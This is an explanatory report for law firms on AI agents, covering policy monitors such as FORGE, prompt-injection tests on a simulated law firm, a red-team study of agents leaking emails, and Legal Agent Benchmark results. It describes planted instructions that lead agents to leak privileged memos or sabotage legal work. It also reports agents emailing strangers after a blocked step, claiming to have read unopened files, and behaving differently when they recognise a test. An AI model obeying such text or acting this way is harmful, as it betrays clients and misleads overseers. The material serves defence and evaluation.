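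A firm can measure some of the probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) proposes testing a tool on examples with known answers and using a cautious upper estimate of its failure rate. For instance, if a redaction tool missed nothing in 300 test documents, the firm could be 95% confident only that the tool fails less than about 1% of the time.

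Combining the numbers is harder. The formula for vᵢ assumes that violations of different policies are independent, but they may not be. In the earlier case, where two policies returned 0.3 and 0.2, the true chance of violating at least one could be anywhere from 0.3, if the less likely violation happens only alongside the other, to 0.5, if the two never happen together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how this assumption can change a decision. An agent redacts a file that has a 90% chance of being sensitive, using a tool that fails 10% of the time, then merges the result with a file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive. The risk that the merged file is sensitive is 27.2% if these chances are independent, but 30% in the worst case, so a system that assumes independence and blocks at 30% would release the file even though the true risk could reach its limit.

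They compared this shortcut with a method that always computes a safe upper limit. On a set of command-line tasks, the shortcut caught 60% of the actions whose worst-case risk exceeded the 20% limit, and their method caught all of them. When they told the system that the input files were closely related, about 39% of the shortcut's blocks were unnecessary. The researchers generated the input probabilities for these tasks at random, so the results show how the arithmetic behaves, not how often agents leak. On long paths, their method's upper limit can drift towards 1 even if each starting risk is tiny, so the system could eventually block everything an agent does while reviewing hundreds of documents.

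### Tests of rival designs

A later paper, *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), restates the basic claim with other examples. In one, a purchasing agent may spend up to 100 dollars at a time and 250 dollars a day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars, each within the first limit, and exceeds the daily limit by 20 dollars. In another, an insurer's workflow correctly passes an applicant with 210,000 dollars of past losses, because only totals above 250,000 dollars must go to a manager. A later document adds 75,000 dollars, which takes the total over that threshold, but the workflow doesn't repeat the check. Three of the paper's four authors list addresses at RunCtrl, another company in this field. The examples prove by logic that the problem can occur, but they don't show how common it is.

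*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that decides whether to allow an action based on what may have influenced it. FORGE counts everything in the model's context as an influence. In the two-bidder case, it would let a fresh session containing nothing from Linden draft for Marlow, but would block a session that had loaded Monday's note, provided it had recorded where the note came from. Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar case on OpenClaw, a personal agent framework in which shared memory can carry information between people who should not share it, and report that FORGE blocked that route.

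They also ran FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Every configuration below also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Added control | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A list of allowed tools, chosen for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
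| FORGE, with rules on what may influence each action | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, with a ban on consequential actions once untrusted text is present | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE's own rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but with them in place the agent failed about 21 more ordinary tasks in every hundred. The list of allowed tools, which is a form of access control, gave most of that protection with half as many added failures. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones may recover better from a refusal. If the pattern holds for legal work, a firm should restrict tools first and use path-based rules only for breaches that those restrictions can't prevent, such as the two-bidder case.

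Strict rules don't always reduce the amount of work an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues also turned the written policies of an airline and a retailer into rules for customer-service agents. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones, although one of the three models did slightly worse on both. These rules described how to do the job correctly, and when FORGE refused an action, it returned the reason so the agent could fix its mistake. Law firms have rules like these too, such as a requirement to run a conflict check before opening a matter.

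Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested a design from Google in which a separate language model writes a new policy for each task. That model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker's document can't influence it. The policy lists the permitted sequences of tool calls and can tie one step to the result of another, for example by allowing a refund only to a sender and for an amount that the agent has found in the payment history. Agents under these policies completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones. The researchers then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls could still carry out the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where they did about twice as well as a list of allowed tools.

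A firm could use the same technique to require that any price in Marlow's letter appear in Marlow's own instructions. That would block the £215 million figure without a ledger, but the agent could still advise Marlow in general terms to bid high. The firm would still need standing rules, because a lawyer who asks for an offer letter has no reason to mention Linden and may not know that it is a client.

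### When a rule blocks proper work

Several of the published example rules would be unworkable in a law firm. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), once an agent reads confidential data, the system blocks it from uploading anything to an outside service for the rest of the session. Kaptein and colleagues' rule against leaks scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive item the agent has read, regardless of the recipient. Almost everything in a client's file is confidential, and lawyers routinely need to send it to clients and other appropriate outsiders. A usable rule has to take account of the recipient and the matter.

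Low scores from several policies can also combine to block an action that no single policy would stop. If 20 policies each return 0.05 for the same action, the formula gives a score of 0.64, which might be enough to block it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that tools for managing it don't yet exist.

What the system does after refusing an action also matters. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports testing rules about the order of steps on seven models. Blocking an action with a warning improved compliance for five models and raised average accuracy by 0.019, though two strong models did slightly worse. Ending the task was the worst setting for four of the seven, because the agent had no chance to recover. These results favour steering over the block in Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, which ends the task. For Marlow's letter, the engine could pass the request to a new agent with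 an empty memory.

An agent that can continue after a blocked step may also look for another way to reach its goal. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. In the *AgentLTL* tests, agents rarely kept trying a blocked call, but this doesn't show that they avoid looking for a way around it. Agents that can write programs are the hardest for the engine to check, because it may treat a whole script as one step and miss a forbidden action inside it.

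The engine can also fail. Kyvvu's shared ledger can lag when many agents run at once, so the engine might not block an agent that reads Linden's memo and opens Marlow's file at almost the same moment. If the engine stops working, the firm has to choose between halting every agent and letting them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider halting the only acceptable default where regulators require guarantees, so a firm that relies on agents to meet deadlines needs a backup.

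Kaptein and colleagues advise organisations to start new policies in a mode that records what they would have blocked but lets the work continue. After a few weeks, a firm could see how often its barrier rule had flagged real crossings and how often typing corrections. A firm that uses a supplier's agent may have to work this way, because some suppliers provide logs but no way to intercept an action. It would then learn about the offer letter only after the agent had drafted it.

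## A simulated law firm attacked through its mail and files

Nobody intended Linden's valuation to reach Marlow, but an outsider who wants a firm's information can try to cause a leak by writing something that the firm's agent will read. Suppose the landlord's proposal for the warehouse lease contains an instruction for any AI system that processes the document to attach the tenant's internal notes to its reply. The tenant's lawyer never sees the instruction because she has asked the agent to read the proposal for her. If the agent obeys, the landlord may learn the highest rent that the tenant would pay.

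Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent reads text in a document, message or tool and may follow it as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives the lawyer's request and the landlord's document as one continuous text. Developers train models to follow the request and treat the rest as information, but the training doesn't always work.

A company can keep some agents away from strangers' writing, but a law firm can't do that with an agent that works on live matters, because lawyers have to read what opponents, witnesses and would-be clients send them. In a lawsuit, one side may hand over thousands of documents for the other to review, and some of the people who wrote them would gain from a leak. A lawyer who planted an instruction in a draft contract would risk professional discipline for dishonesty, but the rules of conduct don't bind the lawyer's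 client or a fraudster. Commercial office software has already had this weakness. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user.

### The simulated firm

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks on agents succeed. It uses working copies of more than 50 systems, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and 6,682 tasks in 14 domains, one of them law. Of these, 2,806 are ordinary work and 3,876 are attacks. A program decides whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the systems afterwards, for instance to see whether a confidential email reached the wrong person, and disregards the agent's own account of what it did.

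In 1,998 of the attacks, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, but an outsider has tampered with something the agent reads. Chen and colleagues call these attacks indirect. In the other 1,878, the user is the attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against Google's agent kit running Gemini 3 Pro, and 25.2% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both rates are unweighted averages across the 14 domains. OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 had a lower indirect rate than Claude Code, 17.7%, although Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent.

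The simulated law firm has 195 matter files, with clients, opponents, and confidential strategy notes. Its agents have 37 tools for searching real federal court decisions, reading the firm's documents, drafting, and preparing court filings. In a typical assignment, a supervising partner asks the agent to read a matter file, research the law, and deliver a memo. In 174 of the 200 assignments, the agent also has email, team messaging, or both.

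Each of the 200 indirect attacks on the firm keeps one of these assignments unchanged and adds hostile text to the matter notes, the stored documents, the annotations on court decisions or the descriptions of the tools. None of this text arrived by email, which the attacks used only to send material out. The table gives the number of successful attacks against two of the agents tested, GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's agent kit and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

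| Harm the attacker wanted | Attacks | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential email goes to the wrong recipient | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Case strategy leaves in routine-looking correspondence | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Strategy memo goes to opposing counsel or another unauthorised person | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Privileged information appears in a court filing | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| Legal document contains damaging admissions | 17 | 13 | 1 |
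| Settlement terms give away the client's position | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| Legal advice is deliberately wrong | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Memo hides a judge's conflict of interest | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| Sentencing memo relies on social or demographic profiling | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Case assessment uses prohibited demographic factors | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Letter contains threats | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Agent abandons the assignment for the attacker's task | 17 | 11 | 3 |
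| Total | 200 | 132 | 19 |

Each row covers so few attacks that small differences between rows mean little. But the table shows that leaks are only part of the problem. Most of GPT-5.2's failures produced bad legal work, which a lawyer might sign without knowing that an outsider had influenced it.

Chen and colleagues describe one leak in detail. An agent running GPT-5.4 had to write a privileged memo on whether to settle an invented patent dispute. It wrote the memo, then emailed it to the other side's lawyer with the firm's settlement position and its analysis of damages. It also saved the memo as a court filing.

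### Which agents gave way

| Agent software and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary legal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.6% | 92.6% |
| OpenAI's kit, GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 85.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 90.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 86.9% |
| OpenAI's kit, GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 90.5% |
| Google's kit, Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | 87.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 93.1% |
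| OpenAI's kit, GPT-OSS-120B | 30.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 79.9% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.5% | 94.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 92.6% |

A firm that chose an agent by the quality of its legal work could easily pick a vulnerable one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 completed about the same share of ordinary tasks, but attacks succeeded against DeepSeek at least six times as often as against Opus. A low rate of successful attacks can also mislead. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model that anyone can download, couldn't hold enough text to do the assignments, so it often missed the hostile text too.

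Every agent with an overall score did worse in law than on average across the 14 domains. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 40.7% in law, compared with 17.7% on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way legal work depends on internal documents. An agent has to act on a partner's note in the matter file, but it has no good way to tell a real note from a planted one. Against the model used to develop the attacks, hostile text in the firm's files and research results succeeded 64% of the time without any tampering with tools. In finance, where the text was in web pages, it succeeded 18% of the time.

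In 77% of the attacks, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ignored the hostile text and finished the assignment, usually without mentioning the text. The lawyer would get a sound memo but no warning that someone had tampered with the file, and a weaker agent might open that file next. A firm should therefore tell its agents to report any instruction they find in a document, and test whether they do. Opus was noticeably easier to fool when the planted instruction looked like ordinary office procedure.

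### A stranger who simply asked

An outsider may not need to hide anything if the agent answers messages. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, persistent memory and access to a chat server, and let twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it.

A researcher told an agent called Ash, which he did not own, that he was running out of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the sender, subject and message number of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the text of nine unrelated emails. In a law firm, such a list alone could reveal who the clients are and which of them are being sued.

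Another agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number contained in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent supplied the full text, including the number, bank details and medical information. It reacted to the wording of the request and missed what the answer would disclose. A firm that tests its agent only with blunt requests for secrets would overestimate how secure it is.

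These agents were easier targets than a law firm's should be. They had almost no restrictions on their tools, and both of the agents that leaked emails ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that agents can fail in this way, without estimating how often, and they also record attacks that didn't work. Still, a firm that lets an agent answer enquiries from the public would expose it to the same kind of attack. The access limits discussed earlier matter most here, since an agent can't leak emails from a mailbox it can't open.

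### From the simulation to a real firm

The rates in the simulated firm assume that an attacker has already placed text where the agent will read it, so they don't measure how likely a real firm is to suffer a leak. Altering a partner's strategy notes or a tool's description would usually take a break-in, a dishonest insider or a compromised supplier. Stored documents are easier to reach, because lawyers routinely file what the other side sends. But the attacker's documents in the simulation could pass as the firm's own memos, and a model may be less likely to be misled by a proposal that clearly comes from the landlord.

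An AI agent revised each legal attack over up to five rounds against GPT-5.1, using feedback on why earlier versions had failed. The researchers then replayed the best version against the other models. This weakens the comparison between suppliers, because attacks developed on GPT-5.1 may work better against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 than against Claude. Attacks developed on Opus 4.6 might well succeed against it more than 9.5% of the time.

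Repetition also helps an attacker, and an opponent in a long lawsuit has many chances to send documents. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated software through its screen, as a person would, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

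Suppliers have since replaced the models in the simulation, and published results have improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Claude Fable 5 is built on the same model, and Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on its coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) updated the safety results for those two models. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones.

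A failure rate of 2.87% is far below any rate in the simulated law firm, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. It is also high for an agent that reads hostile material every day. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The tested models are also no longer the latest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. A firm should ask its supplier for injection results for the exact model it will use, on work that involves email and documents, because coding results are a poor guide to performance on that work.

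Another difficulty is that newer models more often recognise a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that influence a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour audit, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test would look safer in a simulated firm than in a real one.

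### Defences outside the model

A firm can control what reaches its supplier's model and what the agent may do afterwards, even though it can't retrain the model. Chen and colleagues found that defences written into a model's instructions gave only limited protection, and they recommend controls in the surrounding software.

One such control separates untrusted text from instructions. When Chen and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's kit to OpenClaw, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 40.4% to 26.2% in finance, but only from 66.2% to 65.0% in law. They attribute this to the two kits treating web pages differently but passing matter notes and stored documents to the model in the same way. If they are right, a law firm gains little from a general-purpose agent that has safeguards only for web content. They compared whole products, so their results can't confirm the explanation.

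FORGE, the monitor that tracks what may have influenced each action, gives more direct evidence for separation, though its strictest rules stopped most ordinary work. A firm could try a milder approach with two agents. For the warehouse lease, the first agent would be able only to read the landlord's proposal and fill in a form that accepts nothing but figures, dates and fixed choices. The second would draft the reply from the form without opening the proposal. A planted line could still put a wrong rent in the form, but it couldn't get the second agent to send an email. However, the second agent would miss anything unusual in the proposal that the form has no field for.

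Either approach depends on knowing where a text came from. The document system should take this from its own record of who added the file, since a forger can put any partner's name on a memo. Tool descriptions need the same care, because attacks made only through them succeeded 91% of the time against GPT-5.1.

Limiting outbound actions protects against a narrower set of harms. Of GPT-5.2's 132 failures in OpenAI's kit, 28 fell in the three categories where confidential material went to the wrong people, and 7 more produced threatening letters. An agent that could not send anything could not have completed those 35 attacks, but the other 97 would still have succeeded. For Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the same restriction would have stopped at most 2 of 19 attacks. The restriction is still worth having, because it lets a lawyer correct a sabotaged draft before it leaves the firm.

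The restriction also has to apply before the agent acts. In the legal tests where the user was the attacker, GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's kit defeated 81 of the 200 attacks, but in 22% of those 81 cases it did something harmful before it refused, such as sending an email or creating an invoice. The same model in OpenClaw never did this. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenClaw's software, which either commits to a whole plan or makes no tool calls. A firm that buys an agent should ask to see what the agent had done before it refused.

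Blocking unknown recipients would prevent the simplest leaks. *ClawSafety* (2026), another set of attack tests, found that an agent rejected unknown email addresses however the attacker framed the request. In one test, the agent also checked the details in a trusted colleague's email against five other sources and flagged the email as likely fraud because it was the only one that disagreed. The model made these checks without being forced to, so a different model might not make them. A firm can enforce them in its mail and accounts systems, for example by comparing new bank details with those already on the matter and telephoning the client if they differ.

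A list of approved addresses wouldn't have stopped the patent memo from going to opposing counsel, because she is a known contact on almost every disputed matter and the agent may have good reason to write to her. A rule that also checked whether the document and the recipient belonged to the same matter would have let the memo through too. The firm has to distinguish between documents within a matter, so that the landlord's lawyer can receive the draft lease but never a file marked as internal advice. Even that would miss advice that the agent had copied into the body of an email. For messages to the other side, a firm would do better to have the agent prepare the email and a lawyer send it.

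## What the Legal Agent Benchmark shows about long legal tasks

A lawyer deciding how closely to check the work behind an email her agent prepared needs to know how often agents finish a long task without a mistake. The most ambitious public test of this is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released on 6 May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and over 75,000 expert-written grading criteria. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion.

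Each task imitates an assignment from a partner to an associate. The agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and the documents for one client matter, and must produce finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract.

### One report and its 57 criteria

One task concerns the planned $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions, a fictional company. Commercial contracts often contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party certain rights if the company gets a new owner. For example, a customer might be able to cancel, so a buyer who overlooks the clause may pay for customers it then loses. The partner asks the agent to find these clauses in the data room (the documents a seller opens to a buyer), assess the risk to the deal and write a report for the deal team and the board.

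The data room contains eight important contracts, along with papers that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred pay plan. Harvey planted nine legal issues in these documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. For one criterion, the report must mention that the Pinnacle license stops being exclusive after a change of control. Others require the agent to combine information from several contracts, for instance to add up the financial exposure or reconcile conflicting definitions of a change of control.

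A report that meets 56 of the 57 criteria fails. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete" because the missing one could change the economics of the deal. That is a good reason to fail a report that misses a risk, but most criteria cover much smaller points, and some concern formatting. An agent could find all nine issues and still fail over a severity rating that a partner would correct in a minute. The pass rate therefore measures how often the work needs no correction, and doesn't show how much of the rest is useful.

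### From 7% to 27% of tasks

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra reported in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (26 May 2026) that every model they tried passed fewer than 10% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 7.1%, with each task taking about 22 minutes and costing about $50.90. GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. In July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results from its own version of the benchmark in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models tested passed no tasks.

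As of 30 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), another independent leaderboard. It passed 27.08% of tasks and met 96.30% of criteria. The table shows some of the 33 models on that board.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08% | $10.55 | 29 min |
| Muse Spark Open | 25.00% | $13.63 | 3 h 59 min |
| Wonder | 23.75% | $7.08 | 15 min |
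| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | $10.75 | 36 min |
| Mistral Large 4 OSS | 15.83% | $0.73 | 11 min |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 13.33% | $0.09 | 22 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.17% | $21.38 | 58 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | $25.46 | 33 min |

The two most expensive models in the table scored lowest, so price is a poor guide to quality here. The order at the top is uncertain. The leaderboard uses 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, and each score averages two AI graders' verdicts. Gemini's 27.08% is equivalent to 32.5 tasks, and the fourth-place score is equivalent to 28, a difference that chance could easily produce.

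Some of the rise since May probably comes from fixes to the test. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no agent could meet them. When a pass requires meeting every criterion, these could have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that graders needed to see tracked changes to judge marked-up contracts, and it changed the software so that an agent no longer failed automatically when it ran out of room for text.

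Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is a newer leaderboard that includes models released in November. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8%, followed by the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra with 15.0%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores 8.6%. This is better evidence of progress than the rise from 7% to 27%, because the scores for both generations come from the same test.

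### Why the leaderboards disagree

The 20.8% for Astra for Law doesn't show that it is worse than Gemini 4 Argon, because Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run the benchmark with different software and graders. Vals AI uses Harvey's software, which has tools for reading and editing files, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as graders. Artificial Analysis built its own software, which gives the agent a simple tool for running code, and its current version uses three newer graders.

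The newer version also checks for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source documents don't support. A report with a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. Four models appear on both leaderboards, and their results suggest how much this check matters.

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
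|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | 8.6% | 0.03 |

The three models that often invent things score roughly half as high on the second leaderboard as on the first, although they meet nearly the same share of criteria on both. GPT-6 Astra, which rarely invents anything, scores slightly higher on the second. The hallucination check probably explains much of this difference, but the graders, tools and model settings also differ between the leaderboards.

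Agents earn credit under Harvey's criteria mostly for what their reports contain, so an agent can score well and still add something false. Among the top fifteen entries on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 meets the largest share of criteria (96.0%) and also has the highest rate of material hallucinations (1.68 per task). A reviewer has to check that nothing important is missing and that everything in the report is true.

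### Mistakes that cluster

Gemini met 96.3% of criteria but passed only 27% of tasks, because passing a task requires meeting every criterion. The public version of the benchmark has about 60 criteria per task. If Gemini had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all 60 with a probability of 0.963⁶⁰, or about 10%. Its higher pass rate suggests that its mistakes are concentrated in some tasks.

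Another possible explanation is that the private tasks have fewer criteria. If they averaged about 35, independent mistakes would produce a 27% pass rate. Tasks also vary in length, which could raise the pass rate. If half had 30 criteria and half had 90, the average would still be 60, but about 18% of tasks would pass with independent mistakes.

The public tasks provide stronger evidence, because their criteria are known. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, ran several agents on all 1,251 public tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in Claude Code, met 82.8% of criteria and passed 148 tasks. The shortest task has 23 criteria. If the agent's mistakes had been independent, it would have passed only about 16 tasks, even if all of them had been that short.

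One likely cause is that a single early error can make an agent fail several criteria. If it never opens the Pinnacle license, it misses the clause, the severity, the money and the recommendation, much as the agent that opened the wrong draft of the warehouse lease got both the email and the calendar wrong. Geng and Liu found agents claiming to have covered documents they had not opened. A firm can catch this failure easily by comparing the report's list of sources with the log of files the agent read.

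Clustering also means that a higher average score may not lead to more finished work. Geng and Liu added checklists, reference material and automatic checks of dates, figures and citations. Sonnet's average number of missed criteria fell from about ten per task to six, but the number of tasks it passed rose only from 148 to 150. GPT-5.5 went from 47 passes to 137. The researchers wrote 1,251 sets of instructions, as many as there are tasks, so a firm shouldn't expect the same gains on unfamiliar work. A supplier that advertises better accuracy should also be able to say how many complete documents needed no correction.

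### How much a lawyer has to check

At 60 criteria per task, Gemini's average would mean about three missed criteria in each report that fails. The lawyer doesn't know which reports fail, so she has to check all of them, including the 27% with nothing wrong. If she catches nine out of every ten misses, she would find all three in a faulty report only 73% of the time, and about one in five of all the reports would still contain a mistake after her review.

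The kind of mistake affects how long the check takes. In Geng and Liu's results for Sonnet, missing facts were the largest named category, followed by wrong or missing numbers and dates. A lawyer can check a figure in the report against the contract it cites, but to find a clause the report left out, she has to go back through the contracts.

This makes her time the main expense. Geng and Liu use a rate of $349 an hour for a lawyer, so Gemini's $10.55 would pay for less than two minutes. They estimate that a lawyer would need 20 hours to do a corporate acquisition task from scratch. Nobody timed lawyers on the tasks, so they based this estimate on a broad category of difficulty. If it is about right and the check takes five hours, the agent saves 15 hours, but it may save very little if the lawyer has to reread every contract and redo the analysis.

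Agents can do some of the checking themselves. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that reviewed and then revised a draft passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, a large difference when the best model passed 7.1% of tasks. This is a correlation, so better models may just revise more often. A firm should still require this step because it costs little compared with a lawyer's time.

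The benchmark has far too few tasks to justify lighter review in the practice areas where agents do best. Vals AI reports the highest average pass rate across all models in energy and natural resources, at 30.6%, but the private set contains only five tasks per practice area. To justify lighter review, a firm would need to test the agent on the firm's own work, with lawyers checking every result in full. Even if 60 reports contained no mistakes, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, and the firm would have to repeat the test when the supplier changed the model.

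Larger matters will probably need more review. The median public task has seven source documents, and Geng and Liu found that accuracy fell as the amount of material grew. Harvey has a harder test in which one acquisition can involve up to 80 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. No standard model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria, while a model that Harvey trained for such work met 60.1%. *Recursa* (2026) describes another extension that is closer to searching a whole firm's files. It contains 9,288 files from 266 matters, and the agent has to work out which evidence is complete and current. A 96% score on tasks with a median of seven documents may not hold at that scale.

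### Graders and lawyers make mistakes too

Language models grade every report, and the all-or-nothing rule magnifies their errors. If a grader failed one in every hundred criteria that the work had met, a perfect report with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. Some of Gemini's failures may therefore be the graders' mistakes. A lenient grader would pass reports that a partner would send back.

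Long lists of criteria may also miss what lawyers value. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had attorneys judge legal answers that researchers had prepared at different levels of quality. The grading criteria came from an earlier Harvey benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports how closely the attorneys' judgments correlated with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.91 when attorneys compared answers side by side, but only 0.15 when they scored answers against the criteria. Some of those tasks had as few as two criteria, so LAB's more detailed lists may work better.

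No one has published a controlled test of lawyers on LAB. The 100% that Geng and Liu enter for human accuracy is the standard finished work should meet, and real lawyers would fall short of it. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* did include a lawyer control group, but on seven shorter kinds of task, such as summarizing documents. In a later study of legal research questions, lawyers averaged 69% and AI tools between 74% and 78%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025). LAB passes a task only if every criterion is met, which neither study required. A lawyer who met 95% of LAB's criteria, with independent mistakes, would pass about 5% of the tasks. Gemini's 27% could therefore be better than an associate's first draft or much worse, and a firm can't tell which without giving some of the tasks to its own associates.

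Harvey also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. LawSites points out that the benchmark's tasks reflect a vendor's choices about what good legal work looks like, but doesn't consider it unreliable for that reason. Harvey has since trained its own model, Tenet, on tasks with the same structure, and reports that Tenet came second on LAB. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports a top score of 27.4% on the public tasks, which now number 1,749. Anyone can download those tasks with their criteria, so a developer could have trained on the answers. Independent testing on private tasks reduces that risk.

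The benchmark tests legal work within a fixed set of documents. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) contrasts this with open-ended research, where an agent has to find the relevant law and confirm it is still valid. In Vals AI's runs, the agent has no internet access, no mailbox, no opponent who might plant instructions and no second client whose files it must avoid. An agent that would break a rule to finish its work could still get full marks, because the graders read only the document it produces. To test an agent's conduct, a firm would have to give it a dummy mailbox and several dummy matters, then inspect what it opened, changed and sent.

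## California's guidance on supervising agents

Even the best agents finish only about a quarter of long legal tasks without a mistake, so a lawyer has to supervise them. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, has been working out since August 2025 what that supervision should involve. It has published detailed advice on agents, but the changes it drafted to its conduct rules in June 2026 don't mention agents. From 1 January 2027, a separate state law will forbid lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI.

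### From the court's letter to a third round of comments

On 22 August 2025, California's Supreme Court, which has the final say on the conduct rules, wrote to the State Bar about the comments, the explanatory notes printed under each rule. It directed the Bar to consider adding the principles from the Bar's 2023 advice on generative AI, and any further guidance that new developments might warrant, including on agents. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, attached the letter and told the Bar's trustees that the court had "specifically directed" them to address agents. The letter is milder, because it leaves the Bar to decide what guidance is needed.

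The Bar's ethics committee reconvened its working group on AI, which included outside experts and reviewed live demonstrations of agents. On 13 March 2026 the committee approved draft comments to six rules, on competence, communication with clients, confidentiality, candor towards courts, and the supervision of lawyers and of other staff. The trustees approved the new advice at their May meeting. On 12 June the committee revised the draft comments and invited public comment again until 6 August. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page now lists a third round, open until 12 January 2027, so the June wording may not be final.

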